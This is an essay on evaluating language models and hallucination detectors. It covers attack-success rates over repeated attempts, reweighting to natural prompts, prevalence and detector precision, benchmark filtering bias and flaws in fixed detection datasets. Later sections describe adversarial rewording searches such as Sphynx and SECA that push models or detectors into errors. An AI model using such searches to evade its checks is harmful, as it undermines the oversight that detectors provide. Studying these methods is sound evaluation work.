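Even if every item in a test is valid and every recorded error is real, the failure rate describes only the prompts that the search selected, and people ordinarily send a model different ones. Before applying the rate to ordinary use, a reader needs to know how many attempts the test allowed and how its prompts differ from natural ones.

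### Why ASR@30 is not an error rate

ASR@30 counts a question as a failure if at least one of 30 attempts fails. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 2% chance of answering wrongly on each attempt (p = 0.02), the chance of at least one wrong answer in 30 independent attempts (K = 30) is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. A user who asks once still has only a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

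Inverting the formula does not recover the average error rate, because questions differ in difficulty. If a model always errs on 2% of questions and never errs on the rest, its average error rate is again 2%, but its ASR@30 is only 2%, since repeating a question doesn't change the result. An ASR@30 of 45% could therefore come from any average error rate between 2% and 45%.

SECA's attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded in 18% of single attempts, and its rate of at least one success in 30 attempts (ASR@30) was 28%. The risk varied between questions, since an equal 18% risk for every question on each attempt would have put ASR@30 above 99%.

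Success rates measured over different numbers of attempts aren't comparable either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likens the mistake to comparing two-year survival under a treatment with three-year survival in a control group. Giving the unchanged questions the same number of attempts, as *SECA* does, avoids this problem.

### Right once and right every time

Repeated attempts can also measure reliability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

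pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that gets five of six right has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies pass^4 across the four variants, so it gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

The last column below is the single-try accuracy raised to the 16th power, which is what that score would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of error.

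| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16 if the risk were even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points over 16 tries. Its 16-try score of 63.0% means that about 37% of families would produce at least one failure in 16 tries, which is the same kind of figure as an attack success rate. The single-try column is more relevant to a person who asks one question, and the next column to someone building an automated process that must work every time.

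All the models did better than the figures in the even-risk column because their errors cluster. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from prompts it got right only sometimes.

None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a calibration panel had failed on it. They acknowledge that the prompts aren't a sample of everyday queries. The exam is also a weak measure of factual knowledge, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

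### Reweighting towards natural prompts

A tester who knows how the test selected its prompts can correct for the selection. Let q(x) be the probability that the test draws prompt x, and p(x) the probability that x occurs in ordinary use. Let f(x) be 1 if the model errs on x and 0 if it doesn't. With n test prompts, the estimated error rate on natural prompts is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

So a prompt that the test draws ten times as often as users send it counts for a tenth as much. The table gives an invented example with three kinds of question.

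| Kind of question | Share of test | Share of natural prompts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | 80% | 3% | 60% |
| Common facts | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| Recent events | 0% | 7% | Unknown |

The error rate on the test is 49%. After reweighting to match ordinary use, obscure facts contribute 1.8 percentage points and common facts 4.5, for a total of 6.3. Recent events make up the other 7% of prompts in ordinary use, but the test contains no answers about them. They could add anything from 0 to 7 points, so the true rate lies between 6.3% and 13.3%, and reweighting can't narrow that range. Scaling up the 6.3 points to cover the missing 7% would give 6.8%, but this assumes that the error rate on recent events equals the average rate on the other prompts.

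Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, makes the same point about benchmarks that exclude items by a fixed rule. The remedy is to test the excluded items, as Li did for WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict links between entries in a dictionary database. The rule had excluded 63% of the possible answers to an average query. Restoring them reversed the order of two models on one measure of accuracy, the only reversal in 15 comparisons. The reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the restored entries to have as many links as the original ones.

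Adversarial searches seldom meet the conditions for reweighting. SECA keeps the most damaging of up to 270 rewordings, and nobody knows how likely a user would be to write that one. Selection within a category is also a problem, because if a search picks the hardest obscure facts, the 60% in the example overstates the error rate on the obscure questions people ask.

Natural prompts are also hard to define. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that questions collected from a product reflect what its users think it can do. The questions may change as the product improves.

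Some methods estimate how often a model produces a bad output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that is more likely to give bad ones, then weights them to estimate how often the original model would do so. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but put more of the sampling effort into partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure. To turn these estimates into an error rate for ordinary use, a tester would still need to know how often people send each prompt.

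A simpler approach is to estimate the effect of one weakness at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 69% of HalluHunter's questions about prime factors wrong. If one in 10,000 natural prompts asked for prime factors, and these prompts were about as hard as HalluHunter's, this weakness would cause about 69 errors per million natural prompts.

An apparent weakness may not be real, however, because a search over many topics will find some that look bad by luck. If a model errs on 20% of questions in each of 200 topics, and a tester asks ten questions about each, there is a 72% chance that at least one topic will show six or more errors. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) therefore test each suspected pattern again on separate examples, with a minimum difference chosen in advance. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing method found groups of questions with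 high error rates, but their procedure confirmed no pattern in either.

### How prevalence changes a detector's precision

A test made of selected failures contains a much higher share of wrong answers than ordinary use does. This raises a detector's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, without making the detector any better, as with the labeller that Obeso and colleagues checked. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 400 wrong answers and 50 right ones, for a precision of 89%. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, and its precision falls to 30%.

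| Wrong answers among 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

In general, if r is the recall, a the false-alarm rate and π the prevalence (the share of answers that are wrong), then

precision = rπ / (rπ + a(1 − π))

This detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.6% for half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 2%.

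*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tests this formula on one detector and three pools of data. In two pools, where 100% and 82% of cases were positive, the detector's precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted.

Detectors of invented citations have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a range of language models on bibliography entries, more than half of them false. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the false entries and flagged 5% of the valid ones, so more than 90% of its flags on the benchmark were correct. If only 2% of entries were false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions, about 16% of its flags would be correct, the highest share among the independent tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the false entries but also flagged 70%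 of the valid ones, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct at that 2% rate.

The prevalence of hallucinations hardly affects which detector has the higher precision, because the ranking depends on each detector's ratio of recall to false-alarm rate. A balanced test can therefore show which detector's flags are more trustworthy, but it doesn't measure their precision in ordinary use. The test results have to include recall and the false-alarm rate separately so that users can compute precision for a realistic prevalence.

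Even that calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same on natural prompts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, when attacks made up 2% of cases, one detector of attacks on AI agents had a precision of 11.7% if the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all chosen to be hard. A hallucination detector tested on unusually confusing correct answers may similarly raise more false alarms than it would in ordinary use.

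### Datasets filtered for difficulty

Researchers selected test items for difficulty before chatbots became common. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied adversarial filtering, which removes items from an existing dataset that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. Their algorithm trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of each item and drops the item if enough of them predict the right label. They repeated this with 18 adversaries, mostly BERT and its successors, on four datasets of inference and common-sense questions.

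The filtered sets were harder for nearly all models, and stronger adversaries generally produced harder sets. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence implies another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of this was probably noise, because a few items can change the order when the scores are close. But when the tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. Filtering also favoured items on which human annotators disagreed, so ambiguous labels may have caused some of the added difficulty.

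These experiments used much older models than today's, but a recent example shows that a filter can still be specific to the model used to build it. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options for each of 11,990 questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges, and removed the items it guessed correctly in at least five of eight attempts. Haiku guessed 20% of the remaining 8,128 items correctly, below the 25% expected by chance, as expected since the filter had kept the items on which it guessed badly. GPT-5.6, also without seeing the questions, still chose the right option 52% of the time.

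Bowman and Dahl object that filtering removes questions that test skills the adversary has already mastered, so the dataset no longer covers the whole task. Suppose the adversary, model A, fails 10 of 100 questions, and the filter keeps only those 10. Model B fails 30 questions, all among the 90 removed. On the filtered set B scores 100% and A scores 0%, although A answers 90 of the original questions correctly and B only 70.

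They would prefer larger conventional datasets with more careful labels, alongside occasional adversarial competitions. Comparing highly accurate models this way takes many more test items. By their own figures, detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many as detecting one from 80% to 81%, because most ordinary questions do little to distinguish two models that both answer nearly everything correctly.

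### Why a model's own vote cannot raise its score

Some newer benchmarks filter questions with a panel of models instead of a single adversary. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam dataset, excludes questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. Using a panel reduces each model's influence, but Li shows that some of the bias remains.

In this example, a panel of four models, A and three others, keeps an item only if fewer than two of them solve it. Model U, which is not on the panel, could vote in A's place. The table adapts an example by Li.

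| Item | Solved by the other three | A | U | Kept if A votes | Kept if U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Solves | Solves | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | All three | Solves | Solves | No | No |
| 3 | One | Fails | Solves | Yes | No |
| 4 | One | Solves | Fails | No | Yes |

If A votes, the benchmark keeps items 1 and 3, and A scores 50%. If U votes instead, the benchmark keeps items 1 and 4, and A scores 100%.

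This always works in the same direction. A's vote matters only when the other members are one solution short of removing the item. In that position, a failure by A keeps the item in the benchmark and a success removes it. A's vote can therefore add only items that A fails and remove only items that A solves, so it can lower A's score or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it. Let e be the number of items kept only if A votes, l the number kept only if U votes, and N the number kept if A votes. If s is A's score when U votes, the penalty to A for voting is

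(es + l(1 − s)) / N

which can't be negative. In the example, e and l are 1, s is 1 and N is 2, so the penalty is 0.5, the difference between 100% and 50%. The proof requires that the benchmark score the same answers that A used to vote.

Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels from models with published results on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. A model lost 4.07 percentage points on average with 8 models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, it lost 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64.

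The penalty also extended beyond the answers used in the voting. When Li scored the BigCodeBench models on a second version of the prompts, not used in the voting, members of an eight-model panel still lost 1.24 points. When four of the eight panel models came from one family, models from that family outside the panel lost 0.66 points compared with their results under a more varied panel. Phang and colleagues found a similar but much larger disadvantage for models related to the adversary.

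If a search targets one model and keeps only the questions that model fails, the model's score on them is zero by construction. HalluHunter's adaptive rounds are less extreme because they score the target model on new questions.

Li found little evidence that a penalty for voting overturns rankings. Li compared 75 models on all the original MMLU questions and on those that MMLU-Pro kept. Of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections of the same number of questions. But no individual reversal was statistically clear after Li allowed for the number of pairs, and most of the extra changes involved models that were close to guessing on the kept questions. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on those questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, within the range of 1 to 8 for random selections.

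Clear reversals appeared only when Li added descendants of the panel's models. In all 36, the model that fell behind descended from a Llama 2 model, and the Llama 2 family had held four of the panel's eight votes. Even these reversals can't be attributed to the panel alone, because MMLU-Pro's makers also reviewed the questions after filtering, and the published data don't show which step removed each question.

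### Failures that random samples miss

Random samples of natural prompts give unbiased estimates of the error rate, but they often miss rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the probability that n random prompts reveal no failure is (1 − p)^n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) computes this probability for tests of several sizes.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
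|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A random sample needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. Such a failure would still occur about 100 times in a million uses, which matters if it is dangerous advice about a medicine. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly argues that a deployed model may receive orders of magnitude more queries than its developers tested, so a failure absent from the test can appear in use even if the test prompts were representative.

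If a sample of n prompts produces no failures, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.57% for 520 prompts. This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts may be closer to what malicious users send, as their designers intended, but Kaur had no large public collection of such traffic to check this against.

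An adversarial search can find, in a few hundred attempts, failures that a random sample would probably miss. One valid, reproducible failure proves that the model can fail in that way, however many other questions it answers correctly. Developers can then investigate the cause, or decide that the model shouldn't answer such questions, before anyone knows how common the failure is.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Suppose a search would succeed against 90% of unreliable models and 10% of reliable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unreliable fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). If it would instead succeed against 85% of reliable models, the odds fall only to two thirds (0.1/0.15). The success rate against unreliable models is therefore not enough to interpret a failed search, and Kaur recommends also measuring how often the search succeeds against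 an acceptable model. The whole search counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses, because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones.

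## How well fixed datasets test detectors

Searching for a detector's mistakes is worth the effort only if it reveals something that a fixed dataset doesn't. Commonly used fixed datasets have serious flaws, but researchers can correct some of these flaws without a search.

### Three datasets and their labels

RAGTruth, HaluBench and LLM-AggreFact all test whether a detector identifies answers that a source doesn't support, but none tests whether an answer is true.

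*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers from six language models, each given the same 2,965 tasks. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages per question, described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews, or summarised news articles. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each answer, and a third review settled large differences. The annotators agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, and on the exact words 78.8% of the time.

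One item asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. A retrieved passage recommends a 3D scan between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures", and the annotators marked this as a conflict with the passage. They also marked details that may be true but aren't in the source, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. These details have a separate tag, so users of the dataset can exclude them.

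The six models date from 2023, but RAGTruth remains in use. *LUMINA* (2025) adds answers from Llama 3 8B that another team collected and labelled, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a new detector on the dataset.

*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluBench, a dataset of about 15,000 items, each with a document, a question, an answer and a label. About 10,000 come from HaluEval, an older dataset in which ChatGPT wrote wrong answers on request, and 900 come from RAGTruth. The other 4,000 come from four question-answering datasets that contained only correct answers, so Ravi and colleagues had GPT-4o subtly alter half of the answers. In one item, a football report mentions a 42-yard field goal by Kansas City and a 41-yard one by the Rams. The altered answer names the Rams as the team with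 the longest kick. Human annotators checked 200 of the 4,000 items and agreed with 94% of the labels.

*MiniCheck* introduced a detector of the same name and LLM-AggreFact, a dataset that combines ten earlier ones. Each item has a document, a sentence, and a human label for whether the document supports the sentence. The test set has about 13,000 items, covering news summaries, meeting summaries, search-engine answers and other text. Language models wrote most of the sentences, and nobody inserted errors into them.

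### Lynx and the baseline of passing everything

Ravi and colleagues released HaluBench together with Lynx, a detector they made by fine-tuning Llama 3 on 2,400 labelled examples. Lynx reads a document, a question and an answer, writes out its reasoning, and returns "pass" or "fail". The larger version averaged 87.4% accuracy over HaluBench's six parts, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o and 80.1% for Llama 3 without the fine-tuning. Patronus AI has since retired Lynx as a product, according to the company's *Lynx* page.

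GPT-4o altered answers for Lynx's training set in the same way as for HaluBench. On the part of HaluBench that contains the football item, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.4% to 86.4%. On the RAGTruth part, where the errors occurred naturally, it lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 80.2%. Lynx may therefore have learned to recognise GPT-4o's alterations better than unsupported answers in general.

Lynx's RAGTruth score also overstates how well it detects hallucinations. Only 160 of the 900 answers contain hallucinations, so a detector that passed every answer would be right 82.2% of the time, more often than Lynx. *MiniCheck* uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinations caught and the share of sound answers passed, so a detector that passed every answer would score 50%.

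### Guessing from the type of task

AUROC isn't affected by how common hallucinations are overall, but a detector that ignores the answer can still score well on it. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined ReDeEP, then the leading detector on RAGTruth. ReDeEP uses a model's activations to estimate how much an answer draws on the prompt and how much on the model's stored knowledge. For Llama 2 7B's answers, its AUROC was 0.73 over the whole test set, but only 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions when each task was scored separately.

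The overall score can exceed all three because hallucinations are much more common in one task than in the others. The published results imply these counts for Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Hallucinated answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a business | 123 | 27 |
| Answering a question | 52 | 98 |
| Summarising an article | 51 | 99 |

Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54.4%) and passes 197 of the 224 answers without hallucinations (87.9%). For a yes/no rule, AUROC is the average of these two shares, which is 0.71 here. The ReDeEP paper reports an AUROC of 0.70 for SAPLMA, a probe trained on a model's activations, and 0.71 for a probe trained to predict semantic entropy. The first score is slightly below the rule's, and the second is only 0.002 above it.

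Business descriptions are easy to recognise because their prompts contain JSON, which has distinctive brackets and field names. A simple probe on Llama 2's activations identified these descriptions perfectly. This doesn't prove that ReDeEP uses the same clue, but given its scores on the separate tasks, there are few other explanations for its overall result. The problem is pooling the tasks, not RAGTruth itself, since Niu and colleagues also reported results for each task.

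### Answers leaked into the prompt

Some datasets also reveal the correct answer in the prompt. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of them (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical set and a legal set), the prompts contained both a correct answer and a wrong one. If a prompt lists "Paris" as correct and "Lyon" as a hallucination, a program can classify the answer "Lyon" by matching words, without using any facts about France.

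To test how well such matching could work, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a baseline that compares the words of the wrong answer with those of the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. It has no access to a model's activations or probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on the medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Their probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the leaked answers, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers without seeing the correct one.

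The baseline has the reference answer, so its score of 0.98 shows how much the leak helps. It is not evidence that wrong answers have a recognisable style. Many detectors did not exploit the leak, including SAPLMA, which scored 0.54 on HaluEval, and SelfCheckGPT, which scored 0.43. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that such flaws explain much of the field's reported progress, but these results do not support so strong a claim.

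They treat HaluBench as free of the leak because, they say, models answered its questions freely, but ChatGPT and GPT-4o wrote nearly all of its wrong answers on request. The text-only baseline still scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may also partly explain the 0.91 that DRIFT and SAPLMA each scored.

### Detectors on unfamiliar datasets

A detector that relies on the quirks of one dataset should do badly on another. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned several detectors on RAGTruth, then tested them on SQuAD, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions. The table shows their AUROC with Llama 2 7B.

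| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Some of this drop was inevitable because SQuAD has only one type of task, so the detectors could no longer benefit from differences between tasks. But logistic regression scored 0.69 on RAGTruth's questions alone, and a version trained on those questions still scored only 0.51 on SQuAD. A detector's settings can also affect its score. On Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

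These results agree with the weak transfer that Yao and colleagues found between general knowledge and biomedicine. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report one apparent exception, in which DRIFT scored 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval. But about two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so this was little of a test on new material. After training on RAGTruth, DRIFT scored 0.31 on HaluBench, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

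### Results under standard conditions

Researchers often test detectors with different models, prompts and settings, so published scores are hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues gave 16 detectors the same answers and labels on 17 datasets, with four target models. They grouped the detectors into those that use only text, those that use token probabilities and those that use activations.

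No group of detectors was consistently best. With Llama 3.2 3B as the target model, the average AUROC was 0.661 for detectors that use text, 0.665 for those that use probabilities and 0.659 for those that use activations. These differences are too small to matter, especially since the experiments used a single random seed. Detectors within a group differed much more. MIND and CCS, which both use activations, averaged 0.75 and 0.57 with the same target model.

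Detectors' scores also varied with the task and the target model. With Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA scored 0.93 on the use of software tools but 0.67 on summaries. PRISM, which reads activations after a prompt about truthfulness, scored 0.80 on RAGTruth with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.60 with Qwen3-8B. A detector's score on one dataset with one model is therefore a poor guide to how well it works in general.

Even under standard conditions, the main results don't show how a trained detector would perform on a different dataset, because Li and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts. GPT-4o mini assigned all the labels, so a detector that made the same mistakes would be scored as correct on those items.

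*OpenHalDet* also conflicts with *PARALLAX* on RAGTruth. SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 in *OpenHalDet* but 0.46 in *PARALLAX*, and MIND's scores were up to 0.84 and 0.51, respectively. One likely reason is that *OpenHalDet* reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used RAGTruth's human labels, which belong to answers from older models, so Llama 3.3 70B was apparently processing text it hadn't written. Its activations could reveal little about another model's uncertainty. *OpenHalDet* also gives a single score for RAGTruth, which may be somewhat higher because detectors can guess the task.

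*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of automatic hallucination measures on four datasets and the output of 37 language models. These measures, too, often failed to match human judgements, although using language models as judges, particularly GPT-4, worked best overall. Two teams that use different measures can therefore reach different conclusions about the same answers.

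Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, listed properties that a good test of detectors should have and found that no existing dataset had all of them. The largest gaps were that too few tests used long source documents, which are laborious for people to label, and that datasets lacked realistic labelling mistakes for testing how well detectors cope with them. To fill both gaps, they built TRIVIA+, a dataset with careful human labels and three further sets of labels containing deliberate mistakes. In their experiments, label mistakes made detectors worse, and simply asking a language model to judge the answer was competitive with specialised detectors.

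### What fixed items make possible

Fixed datasets have real advantages, and one of them is that every detector faces the same items. Suppose detector A is right on 820 of 1,000 items and detector B on 800. If each had its own random sample of 1,000 items, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.8 points and could easily be luck. If both had the same items, only those on which one was right and the other wrong would matter. With 40 such items in A's favour and 20 in B's, the standard error of the difference is about

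√(40 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.0077

or 0.8 points. The same difference is now about 2.6 standard errors and unlikely to be luck.

*MiniCheck* uses a paired comparison of this kind to decide which detectors are statistically indistinguishable from the best on each part of LLM-AggreFact. It resamples the shared items 1,000 times and recalculates the difference between detectors each time. This comparison can't be made when a search produces different items for each detector.

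When a dataset is published, other people can also check its labels. For example, readers can judge whether "for the best pictures" really contradicts the ultrasound passage, which also recommends weeks 20 to 32 for good pictures. Other teams can repeat a result and find out what produced it. Dubanowska and colleagues used the original paper's answers and labels to show that ReDeEP's score depended on the mix of tasks.

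### Errors that a model writes once

A test isn't adversarial just because a language model wrote its errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HaluCheck, a dataset of about 42,000 pairs in English and Chinese. Most pairs contain a sound text and an altered version. The texts are factual passages, answers to questions, or records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Three language models made the alterations, and a pair stayed in the dataset only if all three rated it highly. In one altered passage, Samsung's television service runs on webOS, which is LG's system.

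The models didn't adjust these errors in response to any detector's output, so HaluCheck is a fixed dataset. It avoids the most obvious giveaways: in English, the altered texts had an average perplexity of 12.1, compared with 11.1 for the originals (higher means less predictable to a language model). Individual texts could still contain telltale patterns. One alteration to a passage about a 1940s song added that *Variety* magazine had "explicitly confirmed" the song's chart position and credited its "unique modulation" for its long success. A detector could learn to flag this kind of excessive detail without checking whether it is true.

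Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 5,000 training pairs. Both models got better at detecting errors in HaluCheck's test set, which shared no facts with those pairs. On outside datasets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. A language model wrote the errors in both HaluCheck and the outside English set, so a difference between synthetic and natural errors can't explain the decline on English text. The models had probably learned patterns specific to HaluCheck's errors or format.

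HaluCheck may still be a good way to compare the general ability of detectors that weren't trained on it. Across 14 language models, scores on HaluCheck correlated strongly with success at detecting natural hallucinations. But a high score after training on HaluCheck is weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

### Which flaws a search could cure

If a prompt contains the correct answer, adversarially rewording the question doesn't remove it. Having the target model write its own answers without seeing the correct one solves this problem, and *OpenHalDet* does so even for HaluEval and TruthfulQA. Some detectors may instead guess from the task type. An adversarial search could expose such a detector by looking for sound business descriptions that it flags and unsupported summaries that it accepts, but scoring each task separately reveals the same weakness with almost no extra work.

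A search is more useful for finding weaknesses that a dataset's makers didn't anticipate. Dubanowska and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding negations to the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. A person had to think of trying negation, but a program can test many changes and build on those that cause mistakes. Sphynx, for example, rewords questions to make a detector give wrong answers. But a search that starts from HaluBench's questions will probably stay close to them, so it can't replace a test on a different dataset.

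New items also make it harder for a detector to succeed by memorising old ones, and a search can produce different errors once a detector has learned to recognise the earlier ones. The new errors may still contain patterns from the model that writes them. Training on them has the same problem as training on HaluCheck, so the detector needs to be tested on errors from another source.

People would have to review the items this kind of search finds, because it picks up mislabeled items, just as a search for a model's errors does. Even RAGTruth's annotators initially disagreed about 8% of answers.

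After that review, researchers could fix the set of items and give it to every detector, which would restore paired comparisons. The detector that guided the search would be at a disadvantage, like a model that helps to filter a benchmark. A fair comparison would therefore leave that detector out or combine items from searches against several detectors.

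## Rewording questions to make a detector err

SECA and Hallucination-R1 reword a question until the target model answers it wrongly. A search can also keep the answer fixed and reword the question until a detector misjudges it. Suppose a passage says that Athens became the wealthiest Greek city state in the late 6th century BCE, and a detector accepts that date as the answer to "When did Athens become the wealthiest?" If the detector then rejects the same answer to an equivalent question, the detector is wrong, because neither the passage nor the correct answer has changed.

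### How Sphynx searches

Sphynx, which Leonard Tang of Haize Labs released in 2024, uses a beam search to look for such questions. Like SECA's search, it keeps several of the best rewordings in each round, but it chooses those that bring a detector, not the target model, closest to the wrong verdict.

Suppose a detector assigns a 10% probability of hallucination to a correct answer, and three rewordings of the question raise this to 25%, 20% and 12%. A search that keeps two candidates continues from the first two. If no variant of the 25% rewording leads to an error but a variant of the 20% rewording reaches 60%, the search finds an error that it would have missed by keeping only the highest-scoring candidate.

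In one of Sphynx's examples, which involves the name Paap, the detector raises a false alarm by rejecting a correct answer after Sphynx rewords the question.

Tang reported two scores for four detectors on 100 questions. Question robustness is the share of questions for which a detector judged every variant correctly. Variant robustness is the share of all variants that the detector judged correctly.

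| Detector | Question robustness | Variant robustness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 52.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3 | 33% | 50.3% |
| Lynx | 21% | 32.0% |

Such detectors score about 80% on HaluBench, so generated prompts seem to be a much harder test for them than a fixed dataset. All four are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

### What the drop from 80% measures

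Question robustness is the stricter score. A detector with 80% accuracy would judge all three independent variants correctly only 51% of the time (0.8³), which is almost exactly GPT-4o's question robustness. Variant robustness is an ordinary average, so it is fairer to compare with 80%. GPT-4o's variant robustness was also only 52.6%, so the stricter scoring explains less than 3 points of its drop, compared with 17 points for Llama 3.

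GPT-4o's two scores are surprisingly close. If every question had the same number of variants, the 50 questions it passed account for 50 of its 52.6 points, so it must have judged only about 5% of the variants of the other 50 questions correctly. The same calculation gives 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 14% for Lynx and 26% for Llama 3.

GPT-4o therefore tended to get either all of a question's variants right or nearly all of them wrong. The search may have been good at finding harmful wordings. But GPT-4o may also have misjudged some of these answers whatever the wording, perhaps because the label was wrong. Scores for the same 100 questions in their original wording would help to settle this, but Tang didn't report any. If GPT-4o would have got 20 of the originals wrong, as an accuracy of 80% suggests, rewording caused only about 30 of its 50 failures. Some of those 30 might have occurred with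 random rewordings too, but Tang didn't report scores for those either.

The ranking is also uncertain. Lynx came last, although its larger version had the best average on HaluBench in its makers' own tests. Its fine-tuning may have made it more sensitive to wording, but if Lynx guided the search, that alone would have put it at a disadvantage. With only 100 questions, each question robustness score is uncertain by up to 10 points either way, so GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be due to chance.

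Haize Labs sells this kind of testing. In a talk written up in AI Engineer's *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era* (2025), Tang argues against fixed datasets because a system can pass every example in one and still fail on a slightly different wording. That is true, but it is a reason to test more wordings, and random ones might be enough.

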